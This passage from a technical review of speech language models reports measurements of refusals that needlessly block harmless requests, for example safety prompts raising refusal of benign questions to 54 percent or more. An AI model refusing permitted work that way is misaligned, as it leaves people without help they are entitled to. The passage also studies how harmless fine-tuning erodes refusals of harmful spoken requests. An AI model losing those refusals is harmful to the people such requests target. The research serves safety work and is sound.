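| Model | Before | A quarter of the data | Half | Three quarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-Audio | 4.6 | 5.4 | 2.9 | 32.7 |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 7.7 | 13.9 | 18.3 | 24.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 0.2 | 5.2 | 12.3 | 11.0 |

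The rate of harmful answers rose in eight of the nine runs. When the team trained Kimi-Audio on half the data, harmful answers fell from 24 to 15, but with three quarters of the data they jumped to 170. Each figure appears to come from a single training run, so the fall may be chance, and a developer who stopped at half the data could wrongly conclude that the data was safe. Harmless data that resembled harmful content raised the rate the most, to as much as 87 percent.

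These losses hardly showed in tests of ability. In one of the worst cases, the share of harmful requests that Qwen2.5-Omni complied with rose from 0.2 to 30.1 percent, while its score on spoken reasoning questions went up from 59.5 to 60.2 percent. A version of Kimi-Audio that answered 65.6 percent of harmful requests had lost only 5.3 points on reasoning.

The type of answer in the training data may affect how well a model keeps its refusals. Roh and colleagues also trained Audio Flamingo 3 and Qwen2.5-Omni on examples that included written-out reasoning, and harmful compliance on AdvBench rose by less than 1 point. In one case, Qwen2.5-Omni began to comply with a request but switched to refusing while reasoning. The recordings differed too, so the reasoning may not explain the whole difference.

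### A weaker refusal signal

Since the encoders were frozen, they passed on exactly the same information about each recording before and after fine-tuning. The damage had to come from the backbone. To find it, Roh and colleagues split the 520 AdvBench requests into those that the original model refused, $R$, and those that it answered, $C$. At each layer they calculated

$$r = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{x\in R} h_x-\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{x\in C} h_x, \qquad p(x)=h_x\cdot\frac{r}{\lVert r\rVert},$$

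where $h_x$ is the hidden state at the end of request $x$. The refusal signal $p(x)$ measures how far that state points in the direction typical of refused requests. In two dimensions, if the direction of length 1 is $(0.6, 0.8)$, a hidden state of $(10, 5)$ gives a signal of $6+4=10$.

In both models the team analyzed, the signal rose sharply between layers 20 and 26 of the backbone, and fine-tuning on speech suppressed it in those layers. At layer 26 of Audio Flamingo 3, the signal averaged about 186 before fine-tuning, 34 in a fine-tuned version that complied with 20.2 percent of harmful requests, and 8 in one that complied with 32.1 percent.

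Roh and colleagues conclude that the models still recognized harm but no longer acted on it. The frozen encoders alone don't establish this, because recognizing harm happens at least partly in the backbone. Foo and Lee's results make it plausible. They could distinguish harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly at layer 8 of Qwen2.5-Omni, where removing the direction barely affected the refusal margin. However, they studied the model before any such fine-tuning. The signal is also rough for Qwen2.5-Omni because the model originally answered only one of the 520 requests, which leaves a single example on one side of the comparison.

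### Training on recordings or on their transcripts

The team then trained the same two models on the same questions, either as recordings or as transcripts. After training on a quarter of the data, chosen for its resemblance to harmful content, the models complied with harmful spoken requests at the following rates.

| Model | Before (%) | Trained on recordings (%) | Trained on transcripts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
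| Audio Flamingo 3 | 7.7 | 20.2 | 2.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 0.2 | 9.4 | 16.4 |

Text training made Audio Flamingo 3 safer, while audio training made it less safe. Both made Qwen2.5-Omni less safe, and text training did so more than audio training. According to Foo and Lee, the two models have the same Qwen2.5-7B backbone, so the backbone can't explain the difference.

Roh and colleagues attribute the difference between the models to how speech enters each one. In their account, Audio Flamingo 3's adapter places speech far from the text on which the backbone learned to refuse, so training on text doesn't affect those refusals. In Qwen2.5-Omni, speech and text overlap more, so training on either disturbs the same refusals. This explanation is reasonable, but comparing two models can't confirm it, and these two also differ in their earlier training.

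The refusal signal doesn't fully match the behavior either. Qwen2.5-Omni's signal at layer 26 was about 42 after this training with transcripts and 37 after it with recordings, even though the version trained on transcripts answered more harmful requests.

### Safer data and safety prompts

One of the two remedies Roh and colleagues tried was to fine-tune on the harmless examples least similar to harmful content. This lowered Audio Flamingo 3's harmful compliance rate below its original level in every run. For Kimi-Audio, the result depended on how the team measured similarity, and one run ended at 21.5 percent on AdvBench. Qwen2.5-Omni's rate on AdvBench rose in every run, to as much as 10.8 percent. Its original rate was so low that almost any change to the backbone might have raised it.

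The other remedy was a system prompt telling the model to refuse harmful requests. The model receives this instruction before each request. In the three damaged versions that the team tested, the prompt cut the share of harmful AdvBench requests answered from 65.6, 24.4 and 30.1 percent to 0, 0 and 0.6 percent. On a second set of harmful requests, Qwen2.5-Omni still answered 5.9 percent with the prompt, compared with 3.4 percent before fine-tuning.

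The team didn't measure how often the prompted models refused harmless requests, so some of this success could come from refusing too much. Lin and colleagues found that problem with other safety prompts. They rewrote harmful questions into similar harmless ones, such as how to obtain an official bank statement instead of a fake one. One safety prompt raised Qwen2.5-Omni's refusal rate on these questions from 0 to 54.4 percent, and another raised it to 10.8 percent. On a general audio benchmark, safety prompts raised Qwen2-Audio's refusal rate by less than 2 points, so testing only on ordinary questions would have missed most of the side effect.

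### Safety training and excessive refusal

A developer can also train the model to refuse harmful requests. Yang, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Reshaping Representation Space to Balance the Safety and Over-rejection*, cite a study of image-and-text models in which adding safety examples during adaptation made the models safer but much more likely to refuse harmless requests. Yang and colleagues experimented on speech models, but they added the safety training after speech adaptation had finished.

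They compared several kinds of training on three generations of Qwen speech models. In each cell below, the first number is the percentage of the time the model gave a harmful response to a harmful spoken question, and the second is the percentage of the time it refused a harmless question. A written instruction accompanied each harmful recording.

| Safety training | Qwen-Audio | Qwen2-Audio | Qwen2.5-Omni |
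|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.7 / 1.1 | 28.1 / 1.3 | 10.0 / 1.7 |
| Complete safe answers | 24.9 / 0.4 | 19.7 / 0.7 | 34.0 / 0.3 |
| First word only, similar harmless questions | 7.6 / 7.8 | 2.6 / 10.1 | 2.2 / 6.2 |
| First word only, unrelated harmless questions | 2.1 / 18.1 | 1.9 / 16.6 | 0.8 / 8.0 |
| Refusing even after starting to answer | 0.3 / 85.5 | 2.5 / 16.7 | 1.9 / 34.2 |
| Reshaping Representation Space | 7.5 / 2.5 | 5.9 / 2.1 | 2.1 / 2.2 |

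Data meant to improve safety can weaken refusals. Training on complete safe answers from an existing text dataset more than tripled Qwen2.5-Omni's rate of harmful answers. It also made all three models answer more harmful requests when they were typed. Qwen2-Audio's rate on these rose from 10.9 to 36.1 percent.

The choice of harmless training examples made a large difference. One version of the training paired each harmful question with a similar harmless one. For example, a question about teaching a dog to kill cats was paired with one about teaching a dog to befriend them. Replacing these counterparts with unrelated harmless questions made the models refuse more harmless requests. Based on text models, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* that safety training teaches a model to associate refusal with every cue in the harmful examples, even cues that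 are harmless themselves. A similar harmless question contains many of the same cues but calls for an answer, so the model has to learn which cues matter.

Reshaping Representation Space (RRS) trains the model's internal vectors instead of its words. It uses the last hidden state before the response, from which the model picks its first word. Yang's team had the model refuse harmful questions by adding a note to the prompt, then calculated the average difference between those hidden states and the ones for the harmless counterparts. They kept only the parts of this difference that most raise the probability of "I", the usual first word of "I'm sorry". Call the result $s$. Training moves the model's vector $V_\theta(d)$ for question $d$ toward a fixed target:

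$$V^{*}(d)=\begin{cases}V_0(d)+s & \text{if } d \text{ is harmful}\\ V_0(d)-s & \text{if } d \text{ is harmless,}\end{cases}$$

$$\mathcal{L}=\sum_d \lVert V_\theta(d)-V^{*}(d)\rVert^2+\lVert\theta-\theta_0\rVert^2.$$

Here $V_0$ is the vector from the original model, and $\theta_0$ are its weights. Harmful questions move toward refusal and harmless ones move away from it. The last term penalizes large changes to the weights. Without this penalty, Qwen2-Audio refused 9.1 percent of harmless questions instead of 2.1 percent.

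RRS reduced harmful answers in all three models while raising refusals of harmless questions by an average of only 0.88 points. It also reduced harmful answers to typed requests, from 10.9 to 2.8 percent for Qwen2-Audio. On a 10-point scale, speech chat scores fell from 6.03 to 5.43 for Qwen-Audio but by less than 0.1 for the two newer models. The team didn't test knowledge or reasoning separately.

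RRS may need a fair amount of data. Yang's team trained on 700 pairs of questions. When Lin and colleagues repeated the method on Qwen2-Audio with 100 pairs, harmful compliance barely changed on their main test (51.6 to 52.4 percent) and rose on another (27.5 to 38.4 percent).

Speech adds another kind of excessive refusal, because background sounds can change what a request means. *AOR-Bench* (Yang, Chun and colleagues, 2026) combines speech that seems harmful by itself with sounds that make it harmless, such as those of a cooking show or an emergency response. Twelve models refused between 17.8 and 66.2 percent of these recordings. A written description of the background lowered every model's average refusal rate, which suggests that the models had made too little use of the sound. Asking GPT-Audio to reason about the whole scene before answering cut its rate from 43 to 18 percent. A safety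 prompt raised refusal rates as high as 100 percent in some cases. Changing the models' hidden states to reduce needless refusals also made them refuse fewer harmful requests.

### What this means for the general remedies

Few studies have measured refusals in speech models while varying one of the general remedies, and there is especially little evidence on replay and merging. Most of the conclusions below are therefore inferences from comparisons between different models.

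Freezing the backbone is the best-supported way to keep refusals. It guarantees that the model keeps its original refusals on typed prompts, and two models with frozen backbones, DiVA and DeSTA2.5-Audio, each refused 98.3 percent of VoiceBench's harmful spoken requests. DeSTA2.5-Audio also receives a transcript of the speech, which may be why its text refusals carry over so well, but DiVA refused as many without one. Freezing isn't essential, since Qwen2-Audio refused 96.7 percent even though its backbone learned to follow instructions during speech training.

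Both frozen models also learned from their backbones' behavior. When the backbone refuses a request in a transcript, training on its response teaches the speech model to refuse the same request when spoken. But audiobooks and ordinary conversations contain few harmful requests, so a developer may have to add recordings of them. Comparing models trained with and without these recordings would show how much they help.

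LoRA offers little protection by itself. Roh and colleagues used ranks of only 8 and 16, and all three models lost refusals.

Replay's effect on refusals is hard to predict because the main speech experiments that used it didn't test refusals. General instruction data may contain few examples of refusals, and in Roh's experiment harmless text made one model safer and another less safe. Replay would probably preserve refusals better if the data included harmful requests with suitable refusals, along with similar harmless requests to limit excessive refusal.

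Merging the trained weights with the original ones restored refusals in some text models, and it might do the same for speech models. Foo and Lee found that refusing spoken requests depends on the backbone's middle and later layers. Merging can move those layers' weights back toward their original values, but this won't help much if the speech vectors never trigger the layers' refusal behavior, which may be the problem in LLaMA-Omni.

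Any later training stage can also undo refusals the model learned earlier. Preference training often comes last, so developers can include safety prompts in its data, but they still need to repeat the refusal tests after any further fine-tuning.

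## Preference and reinforcement learning on spoken dialogue

After teaching a model to hear and speak, developers often train it further on judgments of its replies. The judgments may come from people, another model or a program that checks answers. This stage can damage text abilities that earlier training preserved, because most of the prompts are spoken, but the updates change weights the model also uses for typed prompts.

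A single judgment of a whole spoken reply is also hard to use for training. Moshi, a voice model from the research lab Kyutai that listens and talks at the same time, represents each second of its voice as 12.5 frames of eight tokens. A ten-second reply therefore has 1,000 speech tokens but only about 31 text tokens, at 320 milliseconds each. If a judge marks the reply down for a wrong date, training makes all of those tokens less likely, although only one or two of them caused the error. The updates from the other tokens change the shared weights in ways unrelated to the error.

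### What the reference model holds in place

Direct preference optimization (DPO) learns from pairs of replies to a prompt $x$, a preferred one $y^+$ and a rejected one $y^-$. It compares the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, with a frozen reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually a copy from the start of the stage:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log\sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right]\right).$$

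The function $\sigma$ maps any number to one between 0 and 1. Before training, the two models are identical, so the bracket is zero and the loss is 0.69. Suppose training doubles the probability of the preferred reply and halves that of the rejected one. The bracket becomes $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$, and with $\beta = 0.3$ the loss falls to 0.51. The loss would also be 0.51 if the preferred reply became half as likely and the rejected one an eighth as likely. DPO controls the gap between the two replies, so both can lose probability to replies that nobody has judged.

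Reinforcement learning usually has a more direct restraint. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the model generates several replies to one prompt, and training favors those that score above the group's average. Developers commonly subtract a penalty for moving away from the reference:

$$\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\parallel\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

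Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of training prompts. If they are all spoken, the penalty does not cover typed prompts, which are the only prompts used to measure forgetting $F$. For example, a judge might reward short replies without lists, since lists sound odd aloud. The penalty would limit how much shorter the spoken replies became, but the model could also start giving short, unformatted answers to typed requests for a table, which its training objective would not penalize. *Speech-Worthy Alignment for Japanese SpeechLLMs via Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses DPO to teach this kind of spoken style and removes coding and mathematical derivations from its preference data as unsuitable for speech. It therefore evaluates general instruction following as well as spoken style.

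If the reference model is a copy of the speech model from the start of this stage, keeping the model being trained close to it can't restore abilities that earlier speech training destroyed.

In *Beyond Reasoning Gains*, Phan, Yang and colleagues (2025) argue that in models that handle images and text, too, a penalty computed on the current task doesn't guarantee that broader knowledge survives. When they trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on visual reasoning by reinforcement learning without a penalty, its score for picking out objects in images fell from 65.1 to 57.6. Mixing in other visual tasks, a form of replay, kept the score at 65.2. Adding a KL penalty to that mixture left the score at 65.1 and lowered a reasoning score from 31.9 to 29.6. Replay evidently preserved the model's ability to pick out objects, but the team didn't test the penalty without replay, so the experiment can't show how much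 the penalty protects by itself.

The team's own method, RECAP, replays the same kinds of data but keeps adjusting the weight of each objective. It shifts weight from objectives that have stopped improving, such as using the right answer format, to those still changing or unstable. RECAP scored 67.2 on picking out objects and 34.2 on the reasoning test.

### WavAlign

Chen, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *WavAlign*, studied what happens when preference training covers both text and speech tokens. They worked with VITA-Audio, which alternates the two kinds of token, and Kimi-Audio, which produces them in parallel. The gradient splits into a text part $g_T$ and a speech part $g_S$, which they calculated separately and compared:

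$$\text{ratio} = \frac{\lVert g_T\rVert}{\lVert g_S\rVert}, \qquad \cos = \frac{g_T\cdot g_S}{\lVert g_T\rVert\,\lVert g_S\rVert}.$$

Under preference training, the text part of the update was much larger than the speech part. The cosine between the two averaged close to zero but varied widely, so an update that improved the words had no consistent effect on the sound. The speech tokens received a weak, noisy signal, and Chen's team argues that the noise builds up over a long reply until it disturbs the voice.

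The scores for sound are also less reliable than those for content. The team collected about eight replies from each model to each of 40 prompts, then compared how people and AI judges ranked them. On VITA-Audio's replies, the rank correlation between people and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which later supplied the rewards, was 0.50 for content and 0.15 for sound, where 1 is perfect agreement. On Kimi-Audio's replies, the correlations were 0.58 and 0.29.

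WavAlign therefore applies GRPO only to text tokens and uses supervised fine-tuning on all tokens to keep the speech natural. It combines the two losses as

$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\lambda_t)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}+\lambda_t\,\mathcal{L}^{(T)}_{\text{GRPO}}.$$

A gate sets $\lambda_t$ at each step from the scores $R$, on a scale of 1 to 5, of a group of replies:

$$\lambda_t^{\text{raw}} = 0.8\;\sigma\big(k(R_{\max}-3)\big)\;\frac{\mathrm{Var}(R)}{4}, \qquad \lambda_t = 0.1\,\lambda_t^{\text{raw}}+0.9\,\lambda_{t-1}.$$

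The first factor after 0.8 is large when at least one reply is good, and the second is large when the replies differ in quality. The constant $k$ sets how sharply the gate changes with the best score.

If four replies score 2, 3, 4 and 5 and $k=1$, the variance of the scores is 1.25, so the last factor is 0.3125. The best score is 5, and $\sigma(2)\approx 0.88$. The raw weight is $0.8\times 0.88\times 0.3125\approx 0.22$. If the previous weight was 0.10, the new one is $0.022+0.090\approx 0.11$, so supervised training makes up 89 percent of the mixture. Four replies with the same score, whether all 1 or all 5, give a raw weight of zero, because GRPO learns nothing from a group with equal scores. Even scores of 1, 1, 5 and 5, the widest possible spread, give a raw weight of only 0.70.

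The table shows results for VITA-Audio on spoken prompts. Knowledge is the average over five question sets, and the refusal column uses AdvBench's harmful requests. Expressiveness is a score out of 5 for the generated speech.

| Training | Knowledge | Instructions followed (%) | Harmful requests refused (%) | Expressiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.0 | 26.2 | 94.1 | 2.55 |
| Supervised only | 50.7 | 28.4 | 99.2 | 2.59 |
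| DPO, all tokens | 35.1 | 22.6 | 65.0 | 1.22 |
| DPO, text tokens | 54.4 | 32.8 | 71.3 | 2.56 |
| GRPO, all tokens | 55.4 | 29.4 | 96.3 | 2.43 |
| GRPO, text tokens | 56.2 | 30.2 | 96.3 | 2.56 |
| WavAlign | 57.6 | 32.5 | 97.1 | 2.91 |

DPO on all tokens severely damaged both the model's knowledge and its voice. Restricting it to text tokens prevented nearly all of that damage but recovered little of the lost refusal rate. The team built its DPO pairs from the highest- and lowest-rated replies to each prompt, using the average of content and sound ratings, and only 74 of the 13,510 training examples came from its two safety sets. A pleasant-sounding harmful answer could easily outscore an awkward refusal on that average, though the experiment doesn't test whether this explains the poor recovery in refusals.

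WavAlign raised Kimi-Audio's knowledge score from 69.1 to 70.8 and its expressiveness score from 2.56 to 2.90, while its refusal rate fell from 100 to 99.5 percent. Human raters preferred WavAlign's version of VITA-Audio on 69 percent of items and the original on 18 percent.

The best evidence for leaving speech tokens out of the preference loss comes from a comparison in which the two losses were mixed in fixed, equal parts. Applying GRPO only to text tokens, rather than to all tokens, raised the average on four tests of reasoning, knowledge and instruction following from 48.7 to 52.6. The gate raised it further, to 55.2. With the gate but GRPO on all tokens, the average was only 48.8, so the gate helped little unless GRPO was restricted to text tokens.

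Supervised training alone lowered knowledge scores in both models, and VITA-Audio scored 47.4 when supervised training came before GRPO instead of alongside it. These results fit *Retaining by Doing*, a study of text models in which reinforcement learning caused less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning on knowledge, arithmetic and instruction following. The paper examines on-policy data, which are replies the model generates itself during training, as a possible cause.

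Chen's team says that WavAlign reduces catastrophic forgetting, but all three of its benchmarks use spoken prompts. The gains are evidence that the model answers speech better, but not that it retains its text ability.

### Moshi and its users

Wu, Mazaré and colleagues at Kyutai had already found, in *Aligning Spoken Dialogue Models from User Interactions* (2025), that preference training works better without speech tokens. They let the public talk freely to Moshi, transcribed the conversations and discarded the users' recordings for privacy. A text model, Mistral Large 2, scored Moshi's turns on criteria such as accuracy, safety and whether Moshi interrupted, and wrote better replies where needed. The team then synthesized speech for the users' turns and the new replies.

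Some pairs differ in what Moshi says, and others in when it speaks, so the rejected version might cut the user off or stay silent after a question. The main model trained on 93,490 pairs, with a form of DPO that divides each reply's log-probability ratio by the reply's length. The table gives averages, in percent, over three sets of spoken questions and two safety tests, along with a measure of how many words Moshi says before a long pause.

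| Version | Knowledge | Safety | Words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 36.1 | 70.9 | 20.8 |
| Final data, text tokens | 39.2 | 77.8 | 51.4 |
| Final data, text and speech tokens | 35.5 | 69.7 | – |
| Content pairs only, text tokens | 36.7 | 67.7 | 26.5 |
| Silence pairs only, text tokens | 39.4 | 77.2 | 88.5 |

Including speech tokens made both measures fall slightly instead of rise. XSTest, one of the safety tests, also checks that a model answers harmless requests, so the model can't have raised its score from 61.8 to 70.4 percent just by refusing everything.

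The last two rows make the knowledge gain harder to interpret. The whole gain came from pairs that only taught Moshi to speak instead of staying silent, while pairs that corrected the content of replies barely helped and made safety worse. Moshi probably scored higher largely because it answered more often and at greater length, which is useful in a voice assistant but doesn't show that it recovered knowledge. Its TriviaQA score rose from 22.1 to 25.4 percent, still less than half its text backbone's score on typed questions.

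The same data also raised the safety score of a second version of Moshi, with a slightly different voice, from 66.2 to 77.2 percent, but its speech matched its text less closely. The rate at which a speech recognizer's transcript differed from the model's own text rose from 3.8 to 5.9 percent, whereas for the original voice it fell from 5.7 to 4.9 percent. In human evaluations, preference training clearly improved conversations of about 30 seconds, but longer ones showed trade-offs between coherence, engagement and helpfulness.

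Wu's team also tested Moshi only on spoken input, so these scores don't measure forgetting either. Ohashi, Zeghidour and colleagues (2026) later used reinforcement learning to improve Moshi's pauses, turn-taking and responses to interruptions. They added a separate reward for reply quality so that improving the timing wouldn't make the content worse.

If the preference loss leaves out speech tokens, preferences can't directly improve the voice. *Optimizing Conversational Quality in Spoken Dialogue Systems with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps them in but builds separate preference pairs for content, audio quality and emotion, 165,700 in all. For audio quality and emotion, the model speaks each candidate text ten times, so the replies in a pair can share the same words and differ only in sound. This makes it somewhat clearer which tokens affected the score.

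### Typed and spoken prompts together

In *Closing the Modality Reasoning Gap*, Wang and colleagues propose TARS, which trains a model on spoken and written versions of each question. The model writes four answers to each version. Each set of four is scored against its own average, because a shared average could discourage the answers to the spoken version as a group. Suppose one answer to the spoken version and three to the written version are correct, and each correct answer earns 1 point. Against the overall average of 0.5, the answers to the spoken version would have a mean advantage of −0.25. Against their own average of 0.25, the correct answer gets +0.75 and the other three get −0.25 each.

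Spoken attempts can also receive two rewards for resembling a correct typed attempt. One is based on the similarity of the hidden states across all layers, and the other on how close the two answers are in meaning. These rewards still guide training when every spoken attempt is wrong.

The team used LoRA to train on about 10,000 multiple-choice questions. The table shows the average accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter version of Phi-4-Multimodal on two multiple-choice tests.

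| Training | Spoken questions (%) | Typed questions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 78.1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 72.5 | 79.2 |
| DPO | 75.4 | 83.1 |
| GRPO, typed questions only | 76.9 | 83.8 |
| GRPO, spoken and typed questions | 73.2 | 81.0 |
| TARS | 79.6 | 83.6 |

TARS, which adds speech to the training, did nearly as well on typed questions as training on typed questions alone. It raised Qwen2.5-Omni's accuracy from 71.3 to 76.8 percent on spoken questions and from 76.2 to 78.6 percent on typed ones, slightly above the original text model's 77.7 percent.

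Unlike the WavAlign and Moshi studies, this provides direct evidence about typed prompts, but only for a narrow range of abilities. The model was trained and tested on multiple-choice questions, so new skill at the format could hide some forgotten knowledge. Accuracy on a set of typed open-ended questions rose from 41.8 to 44.3 percent, which is mildly reassuring. The main typed tests didn't cover refusals or detailed instructions.

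Training on typed questions alone also raised spoken accuracy by almost 14 points, more than ordinary GRPO on both typed and spoken questions did. Rouditchenko, Bhati and colleagues (2025) had earlier found something similar in *Omni-R1*. They trained two audio models by GRPO on questions about recordings, on the same questions with the recordings removed, and on ARC-Easy, a set of written science questions. They then tested the models on the audio benchmark MMAU, with and without its recordings.

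| Model | Training questions | Tested with audio (%) | Tested without audio (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | None | 52.7 | 30.5 |
| | About recordings, with audio | 63.2 | 44.6 |
| | About recordings, audio removed | 58.8 | 42.4 |
| | Written science | 60.2 | 42.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | None | 65.9 | 49.3 |
| | About recordings, with audio | 68.6 | 51.7 |
| | About recordings, audio removed | 65.6 | 49.2 |
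| | Written science | 68.2 | 51.7 |

Training Qwen2.5-Omni on written science questions produced most of the improvement that training on audio did. Rouditchenko et al. conclude that GRPO mainly improved the model's reasoning over text. Scores also rose when the model was tested without audio (last column), which supports this conclusion. Before this training, Qwen2.5-Omni could answer about half of MMAU's four-option questions without the recordings, so the benchmark partly tests text ability.

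Omni-R1 trained its model on typed prompts, and the team had expected it to forget how to handle audio, the reverse of the usual risk. The KL penalty was computed on those typed prompts, so it didn't guarantee that audio ability would be preserved. Audio accuracy nevertheless fell in only one run, by 0.3 points, which shows that the lack of a guarantee doesn't always lead to damage. The study tested both models only on questions about audio, so its results don't show how much of the original backbone's text ability either model had.

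### Replaying text preference data

A developer could add typed prompts with preferred and rejected replies to the preference stage:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\text{spoken pairs})+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\text{typed pairs}).$$

The typed pairs should protect behavior that text models learn from comparisons, such as refusing a harmful request, answering a harmless one that resembles it, and using a table when the user asks for one. Replayed instruction data contains only good answers, while training on a pair also makes a specific bad answer less likely.

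DPO constrains only the relative likelihood of two replies, so training on typed preference pairs alone may not preserve the rest of the model's behavior. A KL penalty on typed prompts, like the one Marek and colleagues used in text models, would do that more directly. If the penalty used the original text backbone as its reference instead of the current speech model, it could also recover abilities that earlier speech training had weakened.

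None of the speech studies above replayed text preference pairs. TARS comes closest, but it rewards correct answers to typed questions instead of comparing preferred and rejected replies. Phan and colleagues cite a precedent in InstructGPT, an OpenAI text model whose developers mixed ordinary pre-training text into reinforcement learning to reduce drift. Phan and colleagues expect their replay method to work with preference objectives too, but they tested it only with reinforcement learning and supervised training on images and text.

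A direct test would be to run the same preference training with and without typed pairs, then measure instruction following and refusals on both typed and spoken prompts. VITA-Audio's DPO run on text tokens would be a good starting point because it left the model's knowledge score almost unchanged while refusals of spoken harmful requests fell by nearly 23 points.
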